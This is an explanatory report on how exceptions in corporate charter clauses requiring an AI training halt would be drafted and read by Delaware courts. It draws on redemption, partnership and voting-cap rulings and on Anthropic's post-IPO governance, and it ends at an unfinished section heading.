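# Exceptions and Overrides in Corporate Charter Clauses That Require an AI Training Halt

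## Charter training halts and the exceptions written into them

A charter training halt is a clause in a company's founding document that forbids the company from starting or continuing specified AI training once a stated event occurs. The event might be a test result showing that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Proposals for such clauses usually include exceptions, which permit training that the halt would otherwise forbid. Common exceptions cover government directives, national-security requests, safety research, the directors' legal duties to the company, and rivals that keep training.

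A training halt restricts a company only as much as its most permissive exception does. If the directors may lift the halt whenever they think that wise, the company is about as free to train as it was before, apart from some added paperwork. No court is known to have ruled on a charter training halt, so anyone drafting or judging one has to reason from the law on other mandatory charter terms, merger and supply contracts, and treaties.

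### Why a charter can bind a board

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Filing a certificate of incorporation with the state creates a Delaware company. That certificate is the company's charter, and it ranks below the state's corporation statute but above the company's bylaws and board decisions.

Section 141(a) of the statute puts the company's business under the direction of its board, "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter. Whether to train a new model is an ordinary business question, so the board decides it by default. Because the charter can provide otherwise, a company can take this decision away from its directors in advance, which makes a binding halt possible.

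A limit on the board's authority has to be written into the charter itself. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, ruled on an agreement that a software company had signed with its two private equity backers before its shares began trading. The agreement required both backers' written consent before the company could hire a chief executive, borrow more than $300 million or change the size of its board. Laster held many of the agreement's terms invalid because they took away a significant part of the board's authority but were not in the charter. The company argued that the charter had incorporated the agreement because a few of its provisions were "subject to" it. Laster rejected this argument because a charter is a public document, and one that incorporated a private contract would change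 whenever the parties amended that contract.

Several AI companies already publish safety policies with capability thresholds, and a drafter might define the halt's trigger as whatever the current policy provides. Laster's ruling concerned a contract with investors, so applying it to a company's own policy is an inference, but the same objection applies because a board that can rewrite the policy could rewrite the halt. Copying the thresholds into the charter avoids this problem.

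A charter may, however, depend on facts outside itself. Laster points to the statute's phrase "facts ascertainable", which a halt would rely on because a test result or an agency's order is an outside fact. The statute counts a determination by any person or body, including the corporation, as such a fact. Delaware law therefore allows a charter to make the halt, or an exception to it, depend on the board's own finding, so a drafter can write a halt that the board controls.

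Removing a clause from a charter requires the board to approve and recommend the amendment and the stockholders then to vote for it, as Laster sets out. An exception the board controls needs no stockholder vote, so a board under pressure would turn to the exception first.

Since August 2024, section 122(18) has also allowed a governance agreement to prohibit the corporation from taking specified actions, even though section 141(a) would otherwise leave them to the board. The legislature added the section in response to a line of rulings like Laster's. A training halt could go into such an agreement, but the charter would prevail wherever the two conflicted, and the people who signed the agreement could change it without asking the other stockholders.

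### What directors owe, and how courts review them

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own.

Courts enforce these duties lightly. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that informed, disinterested and honest directors made a proper decision, and they do not ask whether it was a good one. A stockholder who sued the board for recklessly continuing to train after an alarming test result would usually lose. But the rule protects choices the board is entitled to make, and a clear halt in the charter removes the choice to continue training. The court would then have to decide whether the company did what its charter forbids. An exception that restores the board's discretion over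 whether to train also restores the business judgment rule, or something close to it.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty restrains training only loosely, because the statute treats directors as having met it if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. The board has more considerations to weigh than an ordinary board, but about as much freedom in weighing them. Two boards with the same public benefit and the same alarming test result could lawfully make opposite choices, one halting training and the other continuing it.

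### The specimen clause

One example will serve throughout:

> After a Trigger Event the Corporation shall not begin or continue a Covered Training Run until Release, except [exception].

The Trigger Event starts the halt. It can be an event in the world, such as a confirmed theft of weights, or a finding by a named person, such as an outside evaluator's report that a model has crossed a threshold. The clause then forbids the Corporation to "begin or continue a Covered Training Run". The word "continue" is easy to leave out, but without it a run already under way at the Trigger Event could go on for months. The definition of a covered run has to specify whether it includes later fine-tuning as well as the first large run, and whether training by a subsidiary or a contractor counts as training by "the Corporation". The halt ends on Release, which might be an evaluator's sign-off, a stockholder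 vote or a fixed date.

The definition of each of these terms can have the same effect as an exception. If Release means "a determination by the Board that training may safely resume", the company needs no exception, because the directors can end the halt on the day it starts. If the definition of a covered run excludes "research", research runs are exempt from the halt. A reader checking whether a halt is mandatory therefore has to examine the definitions as critically as the stated exceptions.

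### The six parts of an exception

Anyone who drafts an exception decides six things, even if only by leaving them out: what event triggers it, who decides whether the event has occurred, how closely the training must be linked to the event, what training is allowed, how long the exception lasts, and what procedure the company must follow. The following two exceptions, both written for government demands, could fill the blank in the specimen clause.

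The first draft of the exception reads, "except to the extent that a final written order of a federal agency, binding on the Corporation, requires a Covered Training Run, while the order remains in force, and after the Corporation has sent a copy to the Monitor."

The second draft: "except as the Board considers advisable in light of national priorities."

| Part | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
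| Event | A final, binding written order | None; "national priorities" always exist |
| Who decides | No one named, so a court if there is a dispute | The board |
| Link | "requires" | "advisable in light of" |
| Training permitted | Only the run the order requires | Any |
| Duration | As long as the order is in force | No end |
| Procedure | A copy to the Monitor first | None |

The second draft is an override, an exception that takes effect when someone decides to lift the halt rather than when an outside event occurs. Real drafts often mix the two types. A clause might name an event, such as a binding order, and then let the board determine whether the order exists or what it requires. The board may then control the exception in practice, even though the clause ties it to the event. How closely a court would check the board's finding depends on the clause's verb and on any qualifier such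 as "reasonably" or "in good faith".

The words that link the event to the training tend to get less attention than they deserve. "Required" means the company cannot comply without training. "Necessary" is a little looser, since people can argue about alternatives. "Advisable" requires only a reason in favour of training. "Consistent with" requires almost no link. If an agency writes that it values American leadership in AI, almost any training run is consistent with the letter. A drafter could spend pages defining a government directive and still lose the benefit of that definition by using "consistent with".

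An exception to a training halt can be too broad in both scope and duration. An order to retrain one model so that it stops leaking personal data might justify that one run for a few weeks. If the exception reads "except where the Corporation has received a government order", a literal reader could take the order as lifting the whole halt, for every model, and nothing in the wording would reinstate it. Drafters can easily fix this by using "to the extent" to limit the exception's scope and "while" to limit its duration.

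Unlike the other five parts, procedure slows the decision and leaves a record without narrowing what the exception permits. Examples are requirements for written reasons, an outside lawyer's opinion or notice to a monitor. A stockholder would need that record to show later that the board's stated reason was not its real one. A stockholder vote goes further because the stockholders must also agree.

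### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's charters contain

Anthropic's governance is in public view because the company went public in November 2026; it announced the closing of the offering on the 20th (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the filing's 33 exhibits, which include five charter and bylaw documents and the agreements behind the company's trust and its founders' voting share.

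The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describe the company's structure in nearly the same words. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the benefit named in its charter is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds a special class of stock with which it elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share carrying 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally.

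Neither cover summary mentions a training halt, and neither do the outside accounts of the company's governance. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the new charter's voting shares and board seats: the trust elects four of seven directors, and one of those seats needs an additional approval. That approval comes from the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL, adds that the board has a safety and risk committee, and that directors would stay bound by the public-benefit provisions even if the trust's stock passed to someone outside the mission. These accounts cover who makes decisions, but none describes a decision that the charter takes away from those people.

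A summary of a long legal document can omit a mandatory halt, so the accounts above are weak evidence about whether Anthropic's charter contains one. Only the text of the charter exhibits can settle that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the tone of the October filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. A self-imposed halt would fit poorly with that position, which is a further hint that the charter may not contain one.

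The closest thing to a halt in these accounts is a notice requirement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reviewed the certificate as it stood in September 2026, before the offering, and found that the company must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes the purpose is to give the trust time to intervene through the directors it elects. Compared with the specimen clause, this term has a capability trigger and a procedure but no forbidden act, so the company may proceed once it has given notice. It is still a useful precedent for drafters because it put a capability threshold into a frontier developer's charter. loops expected another amendment before the offering closed, so the term may since have changed.

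The purpose clause probably could not substitute for a clause requiring a halt. "Responsible development" describes a way of developing AI, and a board that kept training after an alarming result would argue that its way was responsible. The experts Ortutay interviewed thought the structure gave Anthropic wide leeway to judge whether it was benefiting society. One of them, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, said that the trust cannot make the directors' everyday decisions. If it disagrees with them, its remedy is to remove them, and it may be unable to remove a majority. Purpose clauses also change. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's 2021 certificate contained the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced.

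Much less information is available on OpenAI. Ortutay reports that it is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its certificate to name a specific public benefit. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) covers the company's earlier structure, in which a nonprofit's board had final control. Neither source gives the terms of OpenAI's current certificate, so it is also unclear whether that certificate contains a mandatory training halt.

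The same chapter gives a reason why it matters whether the board may stop training or the charter requires the company to stop. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards "outsized discretion" to protect a mission from stockholders, but left those boards exposed to pressure from employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits. Its main example is OpenAI in 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back within days. The protections the chapter takes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales include provisions in the charter itself.

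Anthropic's finances show what that pressure could look like during a halt. Zinner puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Several of its suppliers are now also stockholders. Some of the computing power serves customers and would stay in use during a halt, but the company would still have to pay for the rest. Directors would be under this pressure when interpreting a loosely worded exception.

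### Which comparisons count for most

There is no case on a charter training halt, so the evidence on how courts would read its exceptions comes from other documents, some of which are much more like a charter halt than others.

Delaware rulings on charters are the most relevant precedents because a dispute over a halt would involve the same kind of document, the same statute and the same judges. A decision of the Delaware Supreme Court also binds the Court of Chancery. The main weakness of these rulings is that the most useful ones concern a company's duty to pay money to holders of a class of stock, and a court might treat a ban on the company's central activity differently. Legislation can also supersede a ruling, as section 122(18) did within weeks of Laster's decision for agreements like the one before him.

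Delaware rulings on contracts, mostly merger agreements, are good evidence of how the state's judges would read terms such as "required" or "in good faith" in a charter, because they read charters largely by the rules they use for contracts. The comparison is weaker where the parties matter. The other party to a merger agreement is a company that bargained for the promise and can sue to enforce it or choose to waive it, whereas a training halt may protect people who own no stock and cannot sue. According to Laster, a charter is also partly a public act, closer to a statute than a private bargain is.

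Contract rulings from other courts can persuade a Delaware judge but do not bind one. Many involve suppliers who blamed a government order for their failure to deliver. These rulings are most useful on straightforward questions of cause, such as whether an order prevented performance or only made it more expensive.

Treaty cases and research moratoria are the most distant comparisons. States have no stockholders or fiduciary duties, and international tribunals enforce their rulings weakly. But treaties offer a long record of self-judging clauses, which are exceptions that apply when the party relying on them considers their conditions met. Corporate law has little that matches them. Moratoria on risky research are closest in subject to a training halt, since they stopped scientific work on grounds of danger and made exceptions for some of it. They show how officials used those exceptions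 but provide almost no evidence of how a court would interpret one.

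## How courts treated exceptions to a mandatory charter duty to redeem shares

The closest comparison to a training halt that courts have decided involved ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy in Chicago. Its charter required it to buy back an investor's shares after five years, with two exceptions. When the date came, the company could not pay in full, and from 2005 to 2011 the two sides litigated in Delaware over what the exceptions allowed. The investor won on one exception and lost on the other.

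### The duty and its exceptions

In April 2000, funds managed by SV Investment Partners (SVIP) paid $26.6 million for preferred stock in ThoughtWorks. Preferred stock carries rights that ordinary shares lack, usually set out in the company's charter. Both sides expected ThoughtWorks to sell shares to the public within a year or two, which would let SVIP cash out. In case that did not happen, the charter let the preferred holders make the company redeem (buy back) all their shares on the fifth anniversary of the investment.

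The company had to redeem the shares "for cash out of any funds legally available therefor", but it could exclude any money the board had designated as necessary for working capital "for the fiscal year of the Redemption Date". Working capital is the money a business needs for everyday bills such as payroll.

The working-capital exception named the board as the decision-maker and covered one year, while the legal-funds limit had no named decision-maker or end date. If the money fell short, the company had to keep applying available funds until it had bought back every share.

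The public offering did not happen. By 2003 ThoughtWorks's managers had concluded that the company probably could not pay the roughly $43 million due in 2005. An investment bank approached 45 lenders, and the largest proposal was for $20 million. The company offered $12.8 million for all the preferred stock, but SVIP did not accept the offer. SVIP demanded full redemption on July 5, 2005. Four days before that date, the board met, found that working-capital needs exceeded available cash, and decided not to redeem any shares.

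### The 2006 ruling on working capital

That decision covered 2005. In October of that year ThoughtWorks asked the Court of Chancery to declare that it could also set aside working capital in every later year before paying SVIP anything. The subsection on shortfalls required the company to keep applying "funds available pursuant to Section 4(a)". Because Section 4(a) contained the working-capital exception, ThoughtWorks argued that the exception applied for as long as the duty to redeem did. On that reading the board could have postponed redemption for as long as it thought the business needed the cash.

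Vice Chancellor Lamb (2006), in *ThoughtWorks, Inc. v. SV Investment Partners, LLC*, rejected the argument. Section 4(a) allowed the set-aside only for the fiscal year of the redemption date, and the cross-reference to Section 4(a) carried over that limit along with the exception. The cross-reference still had a purpose, because the redemption date fell partway through fiscal 2005. If business had picked up later that year, the company would have had to pay over any funds beyond its working-capital needs. Once fiscal 2005 ended, it had to put all legally available funds towards redemption.

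Lamb thought the text settled the question, and the bargaining history supported the same reading. ThoughtWorks had once proposed an exception, with no time limit, for any money that its budget designated as working capital. SVIP sent back a draft that limited the exception to one year, and ThoughtWorks adopted it. The company was asking the court for the clause it had failed to get in negotiation. It also had not acted as if it had a standing right to postpone. It had spent two years planning for the redemption, with board meetings, presentations and an email to all staff, and none of the records from before the lawsuit mentioned such a right.

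The same opinion dealt with another charter term, which required the preferred holders to approve the annual budget and to consent to any contract worth $500,000 or more a year that was outside the ordinary course of business or not in the budget. After a disagreement in 2002, ThoughtWorks stopped submitting budgets and drew up "operating plans" instead. It then argued that a $10 million credit line needed no consent because the operating plans included its credit lines. Lamb refused to let the company avoid both approvals. He also objected to a term in the proposed loan that would have let the bank decide how much cash could go to redemption, because ThoughtWorks would have signed a contract that interfered with its own charter duty.

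A company under a training halt could try similar tactics, such as calling a training run a "systems evaluation", or signing a supply contract that commits it to train and then relying on an exception for legal obligations. Lamb's treatment of the operating plans suggests that a Delaware judge would look past a new label. His ruling on the loan is weaker support for rejecting the supply contract tactic, since he blocked the loan under the consent clause and did not hold that a company may never create its own obstacle. A drafter worried about self-made obligations should exclude them expressly.

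### The 2010 ruling on "funds legally available"

SVIP gained little from its victory. Lamb had held that ThoughtWorks must redeem the shares to the extent that funds were legally available, but he noted that nobody had asked him whether any were. When SVIP demanded $45 million in August 2006, the board consulted a law firm and the financial adviser AlixPartners and found that the company had $500,000 available.

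The board repeated the exercise in each of the next sixteen quarters. It asked whether the company had a surplus, meaning net assets above the par value of its shares, and whether it had cash or could readily get it. It also asked whether a payment would endanger the company's ability to continue as a going concern, meaning to keep operating without the threat of liquidation. In March 2010 AlixPartners estimated the available cash at about $1 million to $3 million. The board, which had just learned that a significant customer was falling behind on its bills, declared a redemption of $0.00.

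By the time of trial, the board had redeemed shares eight times, for a total of $4.1 million. SVIP claimed about $66.9 million because dividends on its stock had been compounding at 9% a year. It had declined to exchange its share certificates for the small amounts offered.

SVIP argued that "funds legally available" meant surplus. Its expert valued ThoughtWorks's equity at between $68 million and $137 million, enough to cover the whole claim even at the low end. In *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2010) held that the two terms differ. "Funds" means cash or assets that a company can readily turn into cash. "Available" means on hand or obtainable through sales or borrowing. "Legally" means that the company can spend the money on redemption without breaking any law. Section 160 of the corporation statute generally limits redemptions to surplus, and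 a much older judge-made rule forbids a company to redeem shares when it is insolvent or the payment would make it so. A company can have a large surplus on paper and very little cash, as was the case at ThoughtWorks, whose most valuable asset was its staff.

The next question was how closely the court should check the board's figure. Laster held that when directors have deliberated over a judgment of this kind, the court does not redo the calculation. A plaintiff who wants to upset the figure has to prove one of three things:

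- the board acted in bad faith;
- it relied on unreliable methods and data; or
- its determination was so far off the mark that it amounted to actual or constructive fraud. (Constructive fraud needs no proof of an intent to deceive.)

SVIP proved none of them. Its expert had not considered how much ThoughtWorks could pay and stay in business, or where the money would come from. The board's advisers had contacted seventy possible sources of finance and obtained an offer that would have yielded about $23 million for redemption, provided that all the preferred holders gave up their shares. SVIP declined. Laster treated that offer as the best evidence of what the company could raise for a complete redemption, and he called the board's process "impeccable".

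To favour the investors, the charter even required the company to value its assets at the highest amount the law allowed when calculating what was available for redemption. Laster held that this wording could not create cash and did not remove the need for judgment. A drafter who tells the board to read an exception narrowly may gain just as little.

Courts defer less to directors who have the money to redeem but prefer to use it for something else than to directors who cannot find the money. Laster contrasted ThoughtWorks with *Mueller v. Kraeuter & Co.*, a 1942 New Jersey case in which the directors had spent more than the redemption price on expanding the business. The court ordered the company to take steps to redeem.

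The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in November 2011. In *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc*, Justice Ridgely (2011) restated the three-part test and held that SVIP had failed to prove its case even under its own definition of "funds legally available." The court therefore never decided whether the phrase means surplus, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (2012) explains. The test binds the Court of Chancery, but Laster's definition has only a trial court's authority.

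### Applying the rulings to the specimen clause

Suppose the blank in the specimen clause reads "except a run that the Board designates as necessary to serve existing customers, until the end of the fiscal year of the Trigger Event." The board would have wide power under this exception, but on Lamb's reading the exception would end with the fiscal year, whatever the board then thought customers needed. ThoughtWorks's working-capital exception also expired on schedule, even though it gave the board more express power than the legal-funds limit did.

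Suppose the blank reads "except to the extent that training is necessary for the Corporation to continue as a going concern." Someone would have to forecast the company's revenue without a new model, whether its suppliers would wait for payment, and its access to loans, even though the exception does not mention the board and sounds like a question of fact. ThoughtWorks's directors made similar forecasts, and the court deferred to them, although the legal-funds limit did not say that they should decide. It also did not make the board's finding "conclusive and binding", as some clauses do.

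If a charter does not say who decides whether an exception applies, a court will probably decide when the question is whether a federal agency has issued a final order. When the answer depends on a business forecast, the directors will make the forecast first and a judge may be reluctant to replace it, so the directors may effectively decide. The directors of a company like Anthropic, with tens of billions of dollars in commitments falling due within a year, could honestly conclude that a long halt threatened its survival. An exception for financial necessity could then release the company from the halt when halting was most expensive.

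SVIP's experience also shows that defeating a single exception may not help much. In 2006, SVIP established that the board could no longer hold back working capital as such. The directors then considered much the same needs, including payroll and late-paying customers, when deciding how much the company could pay and remain a going concern.

### Where the comparison weakens

Lamb's ruling should apply well to a training halt. He read a date in a charter by the ordinary rules for reading contracts, and his reasoning did not depend on the duty being a duty to pay. The 2010 ruling is a less certain guide because, as Laster wrote, the law would have implied a comparable limit even if the charter had left out "funds legally available".

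A later case tested that statement. The charter of TradingScreen, which ran an electronic trading platform, required redemption and did not contain the phrase. Its preferred holders demanded redemption in 2013. A committee of directors forecast that the company's cash would fall to a low of $27.2 million and decided to keep $20 million, partly to reassure trading partners that the company was sound. That left $7.2 million for the first round of redemptions.

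The investors said that the company should have to prove that spending one more dollar would have made it insolvent. Laster (2021) disagreed in *Continental Investors Fund LLC v. Tradingscreen Inc., et al*. The law implied the limit on what the company could spend on redemptions, and the stockholder had to prove that the company had more money it could lawfully spend. Directors did not have to redeem shares until the company was nearly insolvent, and could keep enough money to operate for the foreseeable future, which the company's committee had put at two years.

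An old rule against redemptions that cause insolvency had come to protect a cash reserve based on a two-year plan. In *TCV VI, L.P. v. TradingScreen Inc* (2015), a letter opinion from an earlier stage of the case, the Delaware Court of Chancery judge wrote that his ruling had in effect established a legal right to refuse any redemption that would threaten the company's survival as a going concern.

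The TradingScreen directors' discretion had limits, though. The founder and chief executive saw himself as at war with the investors, and Laster said that it would have been "a different case" if the founder had set the figures alone. But two independent directors had pushed the reserve down from the $30 million or more that he wanted. A sale in 2020 brought in enough money to redeem everyone, but the company waited about seven weeks to pay Continental, the last investor still in the case. Laster held that the delay was a breach.

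No comparable background rule applies to a training halt. The insolvency rule protects creditors by stopping a company from giving its assets to stockholders, and a company that stops training gives them nothing. A halt may reduce revenue enough to hurt creditors, but that is an ordinary business loss. If a charter required a halt with no financial exception, a court could not rely on redemption law to supply one. Directors would need another argument, most likely one based on their fiduciary duties. A company can also always stop a training run, whereas it cannot redeem shares with cash it lacks.

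The missing rule might also change who bears the burden of proof. Under ordinary contract law, a party that claims its performance was excused has to prove it. Laster acknowledged this in 2021 and explained that redemption is different because stockholders rank behind creditors. Someone enforcing a halt is not trying to get paid ahead of creditors, so this reason for putting the burden on the plaintiff does not apply. Ridgely also stated the three-part test for decisions about the surplus available for redemptions, not for charter exceptions in general.

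However, Delaware judges defer to directors partly to protect creditors and partly because they doubt that a court can make better business forecasts than a board. A forecast of whether a company would survive a halt is much like the one ThoughtWorks's directors made. The most likely outcome is probably mixed. A court could require the company to prove that an exception applied, but still accept a careful financial forecast by independent directors as good evidence. A company that had kept no records, or whose chief executive had decided alone, would be in a much worse position than ThoughtWorks.

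### How model charters responded

Venture investors' lawyers rewrote their standard terms after these rulings. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American industry's trade body, publishes free model documents for start-up investments. The September 2023 version of its *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* includes an optional redemption section, though the notes say such terms are uncommon in early-stage deals. NVCA (2024) and NVCA (2025) announced further updates to the model charter, but neither mentions a change to redemption.

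The model charter no longer uses the phrase "funds legally available". The company must redeem shares "unless prohibited by Delaware law governing distributions to stockholders". Once it receives a valid request, it must apply all its assets to redemption "and to no other corporate purpose", except to the extent that the same law forbids it. If the law blocks part of the payment, the company must redeem as many shares as it lawfully can and the rest as soon as the law allows.

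The drafters say in their notes that they added the "no other corporate purpose" sentence in response to the 2010 ThoughtWorks ruling, but that after the TradingScreen litigation it is unclear how far a charter can put redemption ahead of other obligations that a board considers more important. They suggest giving investors a right to veto other uses of the company's money while a redemption remains unpaid.

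The NVCA model also charges interest if the company fails to redeem shares "for any reason", at a suggested rate that starts at 12% a year and rises by one percentage point each month until the company pays. TradingScreen's charter instead imposed 13% interest if the company "defaults", and Continental claimed about $6 million under that term. Laster awarded $99,648.85, for the seven weeks in 2020, because a company that cannot lawfully pay has not defaulted. Continental appealed the interest award but not the finding that the company had met its redemption duty in 2014 and 2015, according to the company's brief, *Appellees' Answering Brief* (Ralston, Levy and Jackson, 2021).

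The interest clause may be the more useful precedent for a training halt. It leaves the board's discretion intact but charges interest on a missed payment, so an investor can collect without proving that the directors acted in bad faith. A charter could similarly attach a consequence to training. If the company trained after a Trigger Event, even under a valid exception, the charter could give an outside body the right to appoint additional directors until Release. The model's notes mention that investors in later-stage deals sometimes obtain a similar remedy, control of the board when the company fails to redeem.

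## Wording that lets the board decide whether an exception applies

ThoughtWorks's charter did not specify who would decide what the company could afford, but the court still deferred to the directors. Many exceptions do name the board, and a few words in the exception then determine how closely a court will review the board's decision.

The most important question is whether the exception depends on a fact or on the board's belief about that fact. A charter might except "a run that is necessary to correct a dangerous defect in a released model" or "a run that the Board believes is necessary to correct a dangerous defect in a released model". If a stockholder challenges a run under the first version, the judge decides whether the run was necessary based on the evidence, and the directors' opinion is only part of that evidence. Under the second version, the judge decides whether the directors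 held the belief and formed it in the way the clause requires, so they can be wrong about the defect and still have complied with the charter. Self-judging clauses in treaties work in much the same way.

### Five wordings, from "necessary" to "conclusive"

Suppose a halt is in force and a model already on sale turns out to help criminals break into hospital networks. The board approves a four-month training run that will remove the flaw and make the model much more capable, although an outside security firm has told the board that a filter would stop nearly all the misuse and take a week to build. A stockholder sues. The table applies if the stockholder bears the burden of proof.

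| Exception for a run... | What the court decides | What the challenger must prove |
|---|---|---|
| "if necessary" to correct the defect | Whether the run was necessary | That something less, such as the filter, would have been enough |
| "if the Board reasonably determines" that it is necessary | Whether the directors believed it, on reasonable grounds | That they did not believe it, or that the belief was unreasonable on what they knew |
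| "if the Board determines in good faith" that it is necessary | Whether the directors honestly believed it | Dishonesty, or a judgment so extreme that only bad faith explains it |
| that the Board approves "in its sole discretion" | Whether the directors breached their fiduciary duties | A conflict of interest, bad faith or a failure to become informed |
| if necessary, "which determination shall be conclusive" | Disputed, but at least whether the directors were loyal | At least disloyalty; possibly only that the run was unnecessary |

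Under "if necessary", the security firm's report could be enough to win the case. The directors might reply that a filter is only a patch, and the judge would choose between the two accounts. This wording is best for someone who wants the halt to hold, although a judge may still defer to the board if necessity depends on a business forecast, as in the ThoughtWorks case.

"Reasonably determines" makes the dispute about the board's decision rather than the defect itself. Even if the security firm were right, the board would probably win if another competent firm had studied the flaw and recommended retraining. If the directors had only the security firm's report and ignored it, they would probably lose. Agreements sometimes make reasonableness part of the definition of good faith. Justia's *Norton v. K-Sea Transportation Partners, L.P., et al* (2013) summarises a Delaware Supreme Court ruling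 on a general partner, the party that manages a limited partnership. The general partner had to use its discretion in good faith as the parties' agreement defined it, which included having a reasonable belief about the partnership's interests.

When the document leaves "good faith" undefined, the test can be much easier to pass. In *DV Realty Advisors LLC v. Policemen's Annuity and Benefit Fund of Chicago*, Justice Holland (2013) considered a property partnership in which five Chicago pension funds held 95.1% of the interests. The funds could remove the managers without cause if they "in good faith determine that such removal is necessary" for the partnership's best interest. The remaining manager, DV Realty, delivered the 2008 audited accounts 173 days late and the 2009 accounts about ten months late. The funds removed DV Realty, which argued that late accounts did not make removal necessary.

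The funds had only to believe in good faith that removal was necessary. The argument might have been a good one if the agreement had instead made necessity a fact for the court to find. The Court of Chancery had tested the funds' belief for reasonableness as well as honesty, using a definition from the commercial code. Holland held that this definition did not apply to the partnership, whose standard was "purely subjective". He pointed out that the partnership's agreement, unlike the one in *Norton*, did not require a reasonable belief. The funds' decision stood unless it went "so far beyond the bounds of reasonable judgment" that only bad faith could explain it.

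An unreasonable decision can still be evidence of dishonesty under this test, because a court has to infer what people believed from what they did. In the hospital example, directors who read the security firm's report and gave technical reasons for preferring to retrain would very likely pass. To win, the stockholder would need something like a message showing that the directors wanted the more capable model and were using the flaw as a pretext.

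The phrase "in its sole discretion" can let the board use the exception without holding any belief about the defect. The board may then approve the run because it wants a better model, unless other words in the exception limit the purpose. The word "discretion" on its own may restrain a board more. According to Potter Anderson's summary of *Policemen's Annuity and Benefit Fund of Chi., Ill. v. DV Realty Advisors*, the Court of Chancery held in 2012 that a party with unspecified discretion must use it reasonably and in good faith. That duty came from the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which courts read into every contract to protect what the parties evidently expected. If the agreement specifies the scope of the discretion, the court does not turn to the covenant.

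Directors with "sole discretion" under a charter would still owe fiduciary duties. A stockholder who sued over a training run could win by proving, for example, that the directors who approved it had a personal stake in a chip supplier. Without evidence of that kind, the business judgment rule would protect the decision.

### The "conclusive" clause in CCSB v. Totta

The last wording in the table is meant to make the board's decision final. Delaware's courts ruled on such a clause in a dispute over CCSB Financial, the holding company of a small savings bank. Its charter stopped anyone who held more than 10% of the stock from voting the excess, and it treated "a group acting in concert" as one person. The charter let the board "construe and apply" the cap, and provided that determinations made in good faith and on the information reasonably available "shall be conclusive and binding" on the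 company and its stockholders.

David Johnson, a long-standing stockholder, held nearly 12% of the shares in September 2020, so he could not vote all of them. In November, he sold 19,500 shares to a company owned by his friend David Watson. The sale came eight days before the record date, which determined who could vote at the next annual meeting. On the record date, Johnson reported holding just under 10%. Three of the seven board seats were up for election, and one of Johnson's companies had nominated three candidates, including Watson's son Chase.

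Shortly before the meeting opened in January 2021, the board decided that Johnson, the Watsons and others were acting in concert. It told the inspector of elections to ignore the votes that put the group over the cap. These included the votes of all 37,175 shares held by David Watson's company, although fewer than 20,000 of those shares had come from the November sale. The official count was 359,336 votes for the sitting directors and 322,859 for the challengers. With the votes of Watson's company, the challengers would have had 360,034 and won by 698.

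The board had not looked for other groups. The bank's chief executive, Mario Usera, was one of the directors standing for re-election, and he kept a list of friendly stockholders. Over about four years he had brokered 23 deals in which the company, its directors and officers, or their relatives bought stock from holders he considered friendly. The board let him report his own holdings, even though he had once left out his daughter's shares.

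Chancellor McCormick (2022), in *Totta v. CCSB Financial Corp*, tested the board's action against the charter and then against the directors' fiduciary duties. The charter did not define "acting in concert", so she took the meaning from a dictionary and required an agreement, arrangement or understanding about voting or disposing of the shares. She believed Watson's testimony that he had none. It was unsurprising that he had bought stock from a friend and voted for his own son. The board had therefore misapplied the cap.

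For the second test she used enhanced scrutiny, which is stricter than the business judgment rule, because the board had interfered in a contested election. The board failed this test too. Business Law Today's *Current Month (June 2022)* (2022) reports that she found the board's primary purpose was to interfere with the stockholders' voting rights and that it had no compelling justification.

CCSB argued on appeal that the "conclusive" clause left the directors' duties intact and changed only how strictly a court reviewed their decisions. The company said that stockholders can affect the standard of review by an informed vote in some other settings, so a charter should be able to do the same. In *CCSB Financial Corp. v. Totta*, Chief Justice Seitz (2023) looked instead at the clause's effect, which on CCSB's reading would let the directors escape the consequences even if they had breached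 their duty of loyalty. Section 102(b)(7) of the corporation statute allows a charter to free directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

Seitz drew on *Sutherland v. Sutherland*, a 2009 case about a family business. One sibling, a stockholder, accused two others of using their control of the family's companies to enrich themselves. The two argued that a charter clause made them count as disinterested in their own deals. The Court of Chancery held that a clause with that meaning would be void. Seitz thought CCSB's clause was an even more direct attempt at the same result, and the Supreme Court affirmed McCormick's judgment.

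### How far Totta would help someone enforcing a halt

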